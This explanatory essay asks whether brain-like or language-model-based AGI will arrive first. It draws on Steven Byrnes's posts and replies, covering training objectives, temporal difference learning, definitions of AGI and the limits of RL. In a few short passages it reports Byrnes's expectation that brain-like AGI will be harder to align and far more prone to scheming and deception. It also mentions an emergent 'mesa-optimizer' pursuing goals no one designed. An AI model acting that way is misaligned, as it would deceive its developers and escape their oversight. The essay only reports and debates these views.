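# Whether Brain-like AGI or Language-Model-Based AGI Will Come First

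## The two routes to AGI and what it means for one to come first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or work out how to do, roughly the full range of human intellectual work without human help. Many people who expect AGI think it will be language-model-based, meaning that it will grow out of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, through more computation, more data and further training. Others think language models will fall short and AGI will be brain-like, meaning that it will use a different learning algorithm that works on the principles of the human brain. Such a system would keep learning throughout its life, build an internal model of how the world behaves (a world model) and be guided by reward. It would count as brain-like whether its inventors took the algorithm from neuroscience or discovered it independently.

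Which kind of AGI comes first has practical consequences. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who defends the brain-like view, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that brain-like AGI would take far less computation to train than language models do, so many more groups could build it. He also expects it to be harder to align with its makers' intended aims. Governments that monitor a few giant data centres would then be looking mostly in the wrong place, whereas those data centres are where AGI will appear if the language-model camp is right.

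### How engineers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random, so at first the probabilities are useless.

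Pretraining, the largest phase, fixes that. Engineers run an enormous amount of text and computer code through the network, and at each position they compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the penalty, and makes that change. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in any grammar or chemistry, but the next word of a chemistry textbook is easier to predict with something like a knowledge of chemistry, and the weights come to store it. This is a form of imitation learning, in which the network learns to produce what the author of a text would have produced.

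A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers usually begin by training it on example conversations that show the behaviour they want. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and engineers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

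Human approval is expensive to collect and people are easy to fool, so for some tasks developers use a program as the judge. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, usually writing out a long chain of working first. A checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Because the reward depends on the result rather than on resemblance to a human text, the model can in principle arrive at methods that no author demonstrated. How much this adds is one of the main disputes about the language-model route. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that the abilities of language models still come overwhelmingly from imitation.

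After training, the weights normally stay fixed. When someone uses the model, it can adapt only to its context, the text currently in its input. Researchers call this adaptation in-context learning. Developers connect the model to software that searches the web, runs programs or edits files at its request and adds the results to the context. When a job is too long for the context, the model writes notes to a file and reads them later. The notes last from one session to the next, but using them doesn't change the weights.

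### The brain as a learning system

The brain-like picture has three parts too, and its sharpest difference from the above is that they all run at once, for life.

Byrnes proposes in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised January 2026) that the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain), the striatum, the cerebellum and some smaller regions start out producing signals that are useless to the animal, much as a network with random weights does. Together, these regions make up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The genome still supplies the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, but it doesn't supply the content. The cortex acquires that by predicting what the senses will deliver next and correcting itself when the prediction fails. This resembles pretraining, except that the data are the animal's own experience, including the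 results of its own movements. The result is a world model in which a person can try out an action before taking it.

Prediction alone gives no reason to prefer one future to another. A value system does that, and the leading account of it comes from a piece of mathematics that neuroscience shares with machine learning, temporal difference learning. Write *V*(now) for the reward the animal expects from this moment on, *V*(next) for its expectation a moment later, *r* for the reward that has just arrived and γ for a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The prediction error is

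δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

and learning consists of moving *V*(now) a little way in the direction of δ. Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice. At first the juice is a surprise and δ is positive when it arrives. With repetition the value creeps back to the light, the juice itself produces no error, and if the juice fails to come δ is negative. Because the rule compares neighbouring moments, it can link events that lie far apart in time, an advantage that *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* singles out.

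*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how closely some neurons fit this equation. Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported in 1997 that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward, did not change at an expected one and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Later, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats with light, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. This is evidence that dopamine activity causes learning as well as correlating with it. But there are serious exceptions. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and dopamine also supports learning where there is no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will probably arrive at either a much improved theory or a different one.

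In Byrnes's account, the reward *r* comes from innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the Steering Subsystem. His *Two subsystems* explains why a human cortex and a squirrel cortex, running similar algorithms, end up with different skills. The human brainstem might reward high social status, while the squirrel's might reward burying nuts. Some of these circuits also trigger behavior directly. Mice have a brainstem detector for an approaching bird that connects straight to a circuit for running away, with no learning involved.

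Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic account by another researcher, calls Byrnes's theory far from validated in its details. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules, which would contradict learning from scratch. Newborns offer a natural test of this, and Byrnes can cite Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. But, as he admits, it is hard to show which part of an infant's brain produces a given behaviour. Byrnes also says nobody knows how the cortex learns. Dozens of theories of its six or so layers contradict one another. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who agrees that the cortex learns from scratch, offered a new answer in June 2026 in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*. He argues that any answer must approximate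 a general-purpose algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, run on circuits that neuroscientists have already established, and explain how the mechanisms physically work.

### What would count as AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists the kinds of definition that a Google DeepMind paper found in 2023, including passing for human in conversation, human-level performance on cognitive tasks, the ability to learn new tasks and economically valuable work. Three possible definitions show how much the choice affects which route would count as first.

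Byrnes judges AGI by open-ended achievement. His standard example is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human intervention. Hardly any human could do this alone, but Byrnes argues that groups of humans do it all the time without outside help, and he counts a group of cooperating AIs as an AI. He offers the company as a clear example of AGI, well beyond today's systems, and declines to say exactly where AGI begins.

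A second way to define AGI is by tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts the tests psychologists use on people to give a score from 0 to 100%. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored unevenly across abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, describes these results as strong knowledge alongside critical deficits, notably in long-term memory storage, and concludes that the models do not pass. Newer models might do better. The 2026 comparison also shows that the test-based definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not state whether performing well when prompted by a person is enough.

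Under another definition, AGI arrives when machines can do some large share of paid jobs. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how large the share must be, whether manual jobs count, and how much supervision is allowed.

Language-model agents might someday match an educated adult on every test and do most office tasks on request, but still need a person to keep a year-long project on course. The language-model route would then have won by the test-based definition, and probably by the paid-work definition too. By Byrnes's standard, neither route would have won yet, and a brain-like system could still be first. The test-based definition could also overlook a brain-like system that came first. A newly built one might be able to learn anything but know very little so far, and it would fail a test designed for educated adults. One reply under Byrnes's *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist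 perspective* similarly argues that a child is generally intelligent and a calculator is not. The paid-work definition might miss a brain-like winner too, because Byrnes expects such a system to go from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman before anybody deploys it commercially.

Byrnes's standard favors his side of the argument, while a score out of 100 favors the other. The definition at the start of this section is closer to his because it includes the phrases "work out how to do" and "without human help", but it does not require a billion-dollar company.

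### The present position and the four outcomes

Language models are widely used commercially to write, program and answer questions. No brain-like system does comparable intellectual work. Byrnes does not dispute this, and describes existing simulations of cortical theories as toy models with no practical applications after decades of effort and billions of dollars. Some ingredients of brain-like AGI have done better on their own. Temporal difference learning produced master-level backgammon and chess programs, and model-based RL, in which a system uses a world model to evaluate or plan its actions, is used in game playing and robotics.

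Language models are clearly ahead now, but they could stall before reaching AGI. Byrnes's argument doesn't require them to stop improving. In a note he added to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* in June 2026, he withdrew the word "plateau" and compared language models to chess engines, which get better every year and remain useless at everything else. An earlier footnote in the same post allows for a weaker version, in which language models could eventually reach AGI but slow down so much that another method overtakes them. Asterisk reports the opposing view that a large enough language model may hold so much knowledge, and be capable enough internally, that it needs neither constant learning nor an explicit world model.

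Assuming that AGI arrives at all, there are four ways the matter could end:

1. Language models get there first, with more scale, more RL and better tools, on a recognisable continuation of the recipe above.
2. A brain-like system gets there first, having learned its world model and its values largely from its own experience.
3. A hybrid gets there first, and both sides claim it.
4. Some other method wins, one that resembles neither.

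A hybrid of the two routes would be hard to classify. One example is a pretrained language model whose weights keep changing as it works, with a learned value function and a planner added. A language-model enthusiast would call it the next version of a language model, while someone in the brain-like camp would call it a model-based RL agent pretrained on a lot of text. Most definitions of AGI cannot settle this because they describe what a system does, not how it works, so the answer would depend on the criteria used to separate the two routes.

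The last outcome is easy to leave out because there is little to say about it. Byrnes is fairly confident that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, but he is nervous about ruling out broader categories of method because they include many possibilities he has never thought of.

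## Where the line between a brain-like system and a language-model system falls

People in this debate use at least five features to distinguish brain-like systems from language-model systems: the training objective, whether the weights change during use, whether the system plans with a world model, whether it starts from human text, and whether its architecture copies the brain's. A chatbot and a human brain differ in so many ways that people can tell them apart without deciding which difference matters. But a system can be brain-like in some of these ways and not others, and classifying it requires that decision. So when people argue about which route will come first, they are often partly arguing about which feature should define the routes.

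### The candidate criteria

The training objective is the quantity that training improves. In imitation learning it is the −log *p* penalty, and the system with the lowest average penalty is the one whose probabilities match the demonstrator's. In reinforcement learning it is the expected total of future rewards,

*J* = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

where E means an average over everything that might happen and γ again discounts rewards that come later. No demonstrator appears in this formula, so a move that no human would make is still a good move if it brings in more reward. Byrnes has an example that makes the difference vivid. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, gets its direction entirely from reward, and if the reward were always zero it would go on producing random moves forever. A pretrained language model that has never received a reward writes fluent paragraphs.

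But on Byrnes's account, the cortex learns by sensory prediction, which is neither imitation nor reward learning. Language models also learn by prediction, so prediction alone can't separate the two routes. They differ in what happens to a prediction once it is made. A person who guesses the next word of a speech doesn't say it aloud, whereas a language model's guess is its output, so learning to predict people amounts to learning to behave like them.

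Whether a system's weights change during use can be a matter of degree. A system clearly meets this criterion if doing a job on Monday changes its weights by Tuesday and makes it better at such jobs. But a company that trains next year's model on this year's conversations also lets use change the weights, only months later and for every customer at once. It may also be a mistake to focus on weights. One reply under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* argues that the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can use all its earlier internal activity as a memory, and that this reproduces the way connections in the brain quickly change strength as the situation changes. If so, in-context learning already does part of what the brain does, but language models still lack the lasting kind of change.

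To plan with a world model, a system needs a function *f* that takes the present situation *s* and a possible action *a* and returns the predicted next situation. It then picks the action with the highest value of

*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the place where the action leads. To look further ahead, it applies *f* again to its own predictions. When engineers write this search into the program, anyone who reads the code can see it. A neural network might also learn to do something equivalent internally, with nothing in the code to show it. A reader who thinks language models are the wrong kind of system nevertheless allows, in the same discussion, that a big enough one might contain a generally intelligent "mesa-optimizer", meaning a procedure for pursuing goals that emerges inside the network during training without anybody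 designing it. From the outside it would still be a language model.

The two kinds of system differ in the weights they have when they begin to learn from their own experience. A language model's weights already hold a great deal of what people have written. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a brain-like system to reach AGI from random weights. Such a system would presumably still read the internet, as any AGI would, just as children learn an enormous amount from other people. The distinction depends on whether the system originally got its abilities from predicting text or reads as a person does, with abilities and purposes it already has.

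Requiring a system to copy the brain's architecture is the easiest criterion to state and probably the least useful. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that runs the procedure. Two chess programs may both choose good moves using quite different procedures, and either could run on many kinds of chip. Brain-likeness in Byrnes's sense refers to the procedure, so a program that ran the brain's learning algorithm on ordinary graphics chips would qualify, but a language model running on a chip full of artificial neurons would not.

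People also confuse architecture with objective. A reply under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* separates several beliefs that people tend to summarize as "language models won't reach AGI." Some people may think only that the present setup will fail at any size. Others may blame the objective and expect a transformer to succeed if engineers train it on other data or for another purpose. Others may blame the transformer and expect a language model with a different architecture to succeed. Only some of these people expect AGI to resemble a brain.

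### Byrnes's six categories

Byrnes divided the possibilities more finely in 2023. He drew a diagram of the algorithms that might produce "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world, and sorted them into categories A to F, from most to least like today's language models. Transformative AI is not quite the same as AGI, but it is close enough for his categories to apply here. His descriptions of the categories in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* set most of the boundaries between them. He describes their likelihood in words, without percentages.

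| Category | What it covers, going by Byrnes's remarks | Weight he puts on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Language models, at the end of the range where scale matters most and new algorithms least | Pretty low, together with B |
| B | Language models that depend somewhat more on new algorithms | Pretty low, together with A |
| C | A broad category bordering on language models, which could include some model-based RL systems | Pretty low, though he is nervous about ruling it out |
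| D | Deep neural networks further from language models, again with room for model-based RL | Below E, otherwise unspecified |
| E | Neural networks that are not "deep" and differ in other ways too, as the brain's do | The most likely |
| F | Whatever remains, presumably methods without neural networks | Negligible |

Byrnes thought he might be the only full-time researcher on existential risk from AI who considered E the most likely category, or perhaps even possible. He admits that experts disagree about whether the differences between brains and deep networks matter. He doesn't think the choice between D and E matters much for safety. He studies model-based RL, and he notes that an AGI of that type could fall in C, D or E.

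So the letters do not match the two routes exactly. A and B are language models and the brain belongs in E, but a model-based RL system in C might descend directly from a language model and still plan and learn in the way that worries him. His definition of an "LLM plateau-ist" is similarly imprecise, since it covers people who think that A, B and "usually" C will fall short. In the replies he describes what he expects in increasingly broad terms, first as brain-like AGI, then as model-based RL AGI, and then as any AGI in which RL plays a much more central part than it does in language models.

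The border around C matters for policy. Byrnes wrote that a pause in training ever larger models would probably be good if transformative AI falls in A or B, and maybe good if it falls in C. He thought a pause would probably backfire if transformative AI falls beyond C, because the bottleneck would be new algorithms rather than scale, and he guessed that halting scaling would speed up the search for them.

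### Hard cases

Applying the five criteria to actual and imaginable systems shows how rarely they agree.

| System | Training objective | Weights change during use? | Plans with a world model? | Starting point | Copies the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Reward, from games against itself | No | Yes, but engineers supply the rules | Random weights | No |
| Language model after heavy RL | Imitation, then reward | No | Perhaps, inside the network or in its written working | Human text | No |
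| Language model that updates its weights each night | Imitation, then reward, then whatever the nightly training uses | Yes, with up to a day's delay | Perhaps | Human text | No |
| Video-trained world model that plans | Prediction of video, then a goal or reward | Usually not | Yes, with a learned model | Video | Loosely, if at all |
| Brain-derived learning rule started from a pretrained language model | Imitation, then prediction and reward from its own experience | Yes | Probably | Human text | The learning rule does, the rest may not |

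AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself. It is closer to the brain-like side than any chatbot in its objective, planning and starting point, yet it can only play board games, so a system whose method is brain-like by these criteria isn't necessarily general.

Whether a language model trained with heavy RL counts as brain-like depends on what "heavy" means. In a 2023 reply under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes said that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not count, because it is a fine-tuning step at the end, whereas RL is central to the brain. He also said that language models had largely succeeded by giving up on RL, which was a fair description at the time. RL with verifiable rewards has since become a major phase of training, so someone who had drawn the line at "RL plays a central part" could now argue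 that language models are crossing it. Byrnes disagrees, and by 2025 he was listing RL with verifiable rewards among the things that would not get language models to AGI, because he thinks their abilities still come mainly from imitation. His position is consistent, but it makes the line a matter of degree, and nobody has said what share of a system's ability must come from reward for it to count as brain-like.

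The model that updates overnight would satisfy people who think lasting change is the main thing missing. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, says that AGI needs an architecture for continual learning, and quotes Byrnes as believing that nobody can turn the post-training of language models into one. If Byrnes is right, overnight updates will never work well enough for it to matter how the model is classified.

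The video-trained planner is not clearly a brain-like system or a language-model system. It plans more explicitly than a chatbot does and never learned to imitate authors, but its weights may be as fixed as a chatbot's. A reader asked Byrnes about a similar case, diffusion planning, which generates a whole sequence of future situations and actions together by gradually removing noise from it. He replied that even if it turned out to be the long-sought way to plan flexibly, his argument would still hold, since the technique was at the toy stage and was not part of the existing language-model pipeline. That is a reasonable answer for 2023, but as a general rule it would classify the same system differently over time, because developers keep adding to the pipeline. A planner would count as a rival to language models when researchers published it, and as a feature of them once a company had built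 it into a chatbot.

A system that starts from a pretrained model and then learns by a brain-derived rule is the hardest to classify. It could belong to both routes, because "language-model-based" describes where a system's abilities came from and "brain-like" describes how it learns.

### The case for a blend

Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist, has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If he is right, language models and the cortex already run similar procedures, and the two routes to AGI differ only in what must be added to existing models.

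People might have found the cortex's algorithm without recognising it, so Byrnes's answer that nobody knows how the cortex works isn't decisive. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, which gradient descent uses to adjust the weights. Neurons cannot carry out this calculation in the form that computers use. If the cortex did something equivalent by other means, it would look unfamiliar to an engineer. In Marr's terms, the cortex and the computer could use the same algorithm with different implementations.

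Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a correct and complete theory of the cortex would yield simulations that could do everything the real one does, from vision and language to inventing new sciences and running companies. He uses this test to criticize neuroscientists, whose simulations do very little. But language models do far better on it. They handle language, a good deal of reasoning and some vision, which is about what one would expect if researchers had worked out much, but not all, of how the cortex works.

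Some evidence also suggests that architecture matters less than it might seem. Several designs that work differently from the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, have roughly matched it without clearly beating it. This may be because every sensible architecture hits the same limit and the gains come from scaling, in which case a brain-like architecture would have little to add. Or the limit may come from training a network on a huge body of text. The evidence fits both interpretations because all these designs are trained that way.

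Someone can accept Millidge's claim and still believe that language models lack something big. Perhaps the cortex and the transformer both build a large predictive model, but language models have no real equivalent of the smaller regions beneath the cortex, which supply rewards and help to select actions. AGI would then look like a language model with several components added. This view is awkward for Byrnes because he agrees that those regions are essential. He disagrees only about the cortex, because he thinks its learning algorithm is the main secret of human intelligence and that language models don't have it.

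Whoever discovers a brain-like algorithm will have access to trained language models and most of what humanity has written. So one reply to Byrnes is that people would combine the new method with imitation learning from the start. They could pretrain on text with the new learning rule, or attach a new planner to an old model, and the first AGI would be a hybrid. The strength of this objection depends on how much computation the brain-like algorithm needs. If it needed as much as a large language model, developers would have strong reason to give it a head start with imitation learning. Byrnes guesses that training from random weights would take something like one consumer gaming GPU, in which case a head start would save little.

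In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander compares AI systems by their most recent common ancestor. He lists the landmarks on the way to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Any two systems have their most recent common ancestor somewhere on this list, and two current chatbots share a very recent one. He asks which ancestor AGI will share with language models, and uses the answer to estimate how long a new paradigm might take.

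This makes the dispute a matter of how closely the first AGI will be related to language models. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to emulate the brain's learning on computer hardware. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the field went wrong with language models and transformers, so the first AGI he expects might share the 2010 ancestor. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects deep learning combined with something else. Byrnes's category E goes back further, to the early neural networks, because he doubts that the brain's networks are deep in the relevant sense. By this measure, LeCun is much closer to the language-model camp than Byrnes is, although both say that language models are a dead end.

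The family tree can't represent a system that combines two lineages, because its branches don't rejoin. A brain-derived rule running on a pretrained transformer would descend both from the transformer, introduced in 2017, and from a source that isn't on Alexander's list. Two systems can also share a recent ancestor and behave very differently, while distantly related systems can arrive at the same technique. AlphaZero and a chatbot both descend from deep learning, but for most purposes knowing this is little help in understanding either.

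### The case for a difference in kind

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes objects to calling a new paradigm "just" another variety of machine learning, because learning algorithms can differ a great deal from one another. He cites a 2020 scaling paper which found that the performance of transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, followed different curves as computation increased. If two methods within deep learning can differ like this, he sees no reason to expect a more distant method to follow the curves of today's language models. The comparison shows only that such differences occur, not how large they would be for a new paradigm or in which direction.

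Byrnes's better argument is about how a system gains new abilities. In industrial design, for example, people who see AI as a normal technology expect human engineers to do a lot of work to fit AI to the job. People who expect language models to become AGI reply that AIs will eventually do that work themselves. Byrnes thinks neither humans nor AIs will need to do it. The world's 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and someone who wants to do industrial design learns it. Someone operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without a research project or a new type of human. He expects one AGI design to cover every field in the same way.

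Many in the language-model camp don't see a disagreement here. They argue that if an AI can set up whatever training it needs and then do the task, it hardly matters whether this is called research or learning. Byrnes has answered with the example of learning to run a restaurant. He expects them to suggest fine-tuning a language model on emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or training it with RL in a simulated restaurant, whereas human owners learn without doing either. Such projects can be slow and costly, and may be impossible where the data do not exist.

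This dividing line is more useful than any in the table because it can be tested. A tester could give a system a job for which no training data exist and see whether it learns the job from its own experience or whether a human or another AI has to build a dataset first. But the test measures an ability, and a language-model system with good enough continual learning might pass. So the test could show that today's systems differ in kind from people without showing that their successors must also differ.

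Byrnes also expects the shift to bring a much greater tendency to scheme and deceive. But he concedes that the properties he thinks will make future brain-like systems more dangerous than current language models may be the same ones that a pessimist on the other side thinks will make future language models more dangerous than current ones. In that case, they are describing similar systems and disagree mainly about whether those systems will be developed from language models.

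### How the winner changes with the line

Suppose the hybrid described earlier, a pretrained language model with changing weights, a learned value function and a planner, also went through a very long phase of RL and became the first AGI. It would count as a language-model system if the line were drawn by starting point, or by the brain's architecture, since nothing in the machine copies it. If the line were lasting change in the weights or planning with a world model, there would be a good case for calling it brain-like. If the line were the training objective, the two sides would disagree about whether imitation or reward contributed more to its abilities.

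How broadly each term is defined also affects the dates. Every brain-like system in the narrow sense is a model-based RL system, and every model-based RL system gives RL a central part, so the first system in the broadest group can't arrive later than the first in the narrowest. Anyone who starts by defending E and ends up defending "RL will be central" has made their prediction much safer without learning anything new about AI. People who predict that language-model AGI will come first can do the same by counting anything that contains a transformer as a language model.

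How much the boundary matters depends on which outcome a person expects. Byrnes assigns little probability to A, B or C, so he gives nearly the same answer whether the language-model side ends at B or at C. For someone who assigns most of their probability to C, moving the boundary reverses the forecast. A person can reasonably expect heavily modified language models to reach AGI and still be unable to say which kind of AGI will come first until C is classified.

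The best way to classify a system that combines both approaches is probably to ask whether it would have reached AGI with one part removed. If it would have succeeded without text pretraining, only more slowly, the brain-like method was the essential part. If it would have succeeded with its weights frozen after training and no lifelong learning, the language model was the essential part. If removing either part would have made it fail, it is a hybrid in the strict sense, and neither approach reached AGI alone. If it would have succeeded whichever part was removed, both approaches work, and which arrived first was partly luck.

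Engineers can freeze the weights of a finished system and see what it can still do, but seeing what it could do without human text would require training a second system. That would be cheap if Byrnes is right about the computation required. Otherwise it might cost as much as the first system did and yield no product. Until somebody pays for it, the first AGI's makers could call their system brain-like or language-model-based more or less as they liked.

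## Whether learning from human text sets a ceiling

Many people who doubt that language models will become AGI give the same reason: a system that learns from human writing can only know what humans know. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Language models get their abilities mainly by imitating text.
2. Imitation can give a system no more than people have already written.
3. The training that comes after pretraining adds little beyond that.
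4. So language models will stop short of AGI.

This argument is a reconstruction. Byrnes comes close to making it, but he has defended only parts of it in public. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he explains that he withholds some of his reasons because, if they are right, publishing them might help somebody build AGI sooner.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that AGI has to go beyond what people have written. That seems right, since anyone who does research or runs an unusual business has to work out things that aren't written down anywhere.

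### How much comes from imitation

Byrnes defended the claim about imitation in July 2026, in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. His main argument is that RL gives a model far less information than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the gain at no more than 16 bits per token early on, and about 3 bits for most of the run. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive only a signal of whether the answer was right, which carries at most one bit. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average is nearer a hundredth of a bit, because almost every attempt is a failure that was already expected. Byrnes concludes that even if RL took half of the training computation, it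 might supply only 0.01% of the information.

He also points to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. RL usually rewards only the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, and a model that got most of its ability from RL should drift towards strings of apparently random tokens. The reasoning of current models can be odd, but it is still recognisably human language.

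Commenters attacked both points. One observed that knowing which pastry a particular bakery is known for takes up information but hardly matters, while a general method of reasoning might take up very little and matter enormously. Byrnes largely agreed. Another asked why companies would devote a fifth or more of their computation to something so inefficient. In response, Byrnes reworded a heading. He had claimed that an hour of computing devoted to RL contributes far less to a model's *capabilities* than an hour of imitation, and he now claims only that it conveys far less *information*. This is a significant concession because the argument for a ceiling is about capabilities.

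A commenter replied to the point about readable reasoning that mathematicians also write their notes in ordinary words when the insight came to them in some other form. Byrnes answered with the example of a teenager who takes a first course in number theory and years later understands the most advanced parts of the subject. Her later notes would be unintelligible to her younger self. A model's written reasoning after RL is still fairly easy to follow, so RL can't have changed the model as much as those years changed her. This puts a rough limit on how much RL has done so far.

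Byrnes offers another measure, bits of selection, which is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which a training phase raises the chance of completing a task. If pretraining raises that chance from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and RL then raises it to 90%, imitation supplies about 322 bits and RL about 10. He compares imitation to Mount Everest and RL to an elephant in the room. But this measure favours whichever phase comes first, because that phase gets the credit for everything that separates a working system from random typing, including spelling. One commenter agreed that models have got more of their understanding from humans than they have created, but thought that the gap was by now much smaller than Byrnes's comparison suggests.

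### Whether imitation stops at what people have written

The claim that imitation can produce only what people have already written is the weakest of the four. Authors write about a world they don't fully understand, and that world affects what they write. Predicting the results section of a physics paper requires modeling the physics to some extent, as well as the physicists, so a perfect predictor would contain information that no author had. Real models are far from perfect predictors, and nobody knows how much of this information they learn in training.

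A more practical objection is that no human has read more than a small fraction of what a language model has read. Two results in distant fields may together imply a third that nobody has noticed, and a model that knows both could find it using only concepts from its training data.

Byrnes holds a weaker version of this claim. He expects imitation to make models competent mainly where there are human data and human concepts to learn from, which leaves plenty of room for new combinations. He also concedes that his phrase about models following "the human distribution of outputs" is a bit misleading, partly because they may generalise differently from people in unfamiliar situations. The remaining dispute is whether AGI needs concepts that nobody has yet had, and whether any later training could supply them.

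### What reinforcement learning could add

RL with verifiable rewards has no author to imitate. In its simplest form, each attempt changes the weights by an amount proportional to

(*R* − *b*) ∇ log *p*(attempt)

where *R* is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the average success rate, *p*(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to everything it wrote, and ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that probability. A success makes the whole attempt more likely next time and a failure makes it less likely.

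A pretrained model with a 10% chance of getting each step of a proof right will complete a 20-step proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. But the same model will solve a three-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and RL can use those successes to improve it. If practice on short problems raises the chance of a correct step to 95%, the model will complete the 20-step proof about 36% of the time, and that proof may well be one that nobody has written.

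Byrnes uses the same figures of 20 steps, 10% and 95% to argue that RL adds less than it seems to, because raising the chance of a step from 10% to 95% doesn't create a solution that was absent from the original model. This is true, but a language model gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, so by this standard no amount of training could ever add anything. It matters more whether the process can continue, with each round of solved problems bringing harder ones within reach.

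Reinforcement learning (RL) can take a system beyond human knowledge in some settings. Byrnes cites AlphaZero, whose 72-hour training runs took it past everything people had worked out about chess and Go over centuries. He argues that RL on language models does nothing on that scale today. The models take in the whole body of human ideas by imitation, and RL then "tweak[s] it a bit at the end". A commenter replied that Go has properties that few other subjects share, so AlphaZero is a poor guide to how fast AI will progress elsewhere. Byrnes thought this strengthened his case, since imitation does build a huge body of connected knowledge in messy subjects and RL so far has not.

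Two days later Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning has found many of the cortex's secrets, published *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He was puzzled that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining never does. His explanation is that most of the information in pretraining concerns things nobody cares about, such as the exact wording of a sentence, while RL's single bit is about whether the model did the job. He notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it far more information per attempt, yet works less well than RL. If he is right, the small amount of information in RL does not imply that its effect is small.

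But Millidge also thinks that RL can move a model only a short distance from where pretraining left it. A model can't learn from RL if none of its attempts succeed, so companies first train it on examples resembling the tasks they have in mind. He says that RL on language models doesn't yet have to explore, because pretraining has already covered so much, and that exploration in general remains far from solved. This supports Byrnes, though Millidge otherwise thinks much better of RL than Byrnes does.

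Published experiments don't settle the question. Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by Byrnes, found that when a model trained with RL could solve a problem, the same model without RL generally could too, given up to 1,000 or so tries. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite for longer training, including on tasks where the original model failed on every try, although Byrnes points out that their graphs stop at 256 tries. A third group examined the networks' internals and concluded that RL mostly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has, such as backtracking or questioning an assumption. Byrnes warns that all this work used open models that are now old. A commenter asked whether anyone had given a 2026 frontier model 1,000 tries per problem before its RL phase. That would be a much better test, but the companies that own these models rarely release them in that state.

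### The mathematics of 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is the natural place to look for knowledge that wasn't in the training text, because it has thousands of unanswered questions and a computer can often check whether a proof is right. But it also suits language models better than any other subject, since it has a large human literature and a verifiable reward, so success there doesn't imply success elsewhere.

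In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had instead found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of any solution.

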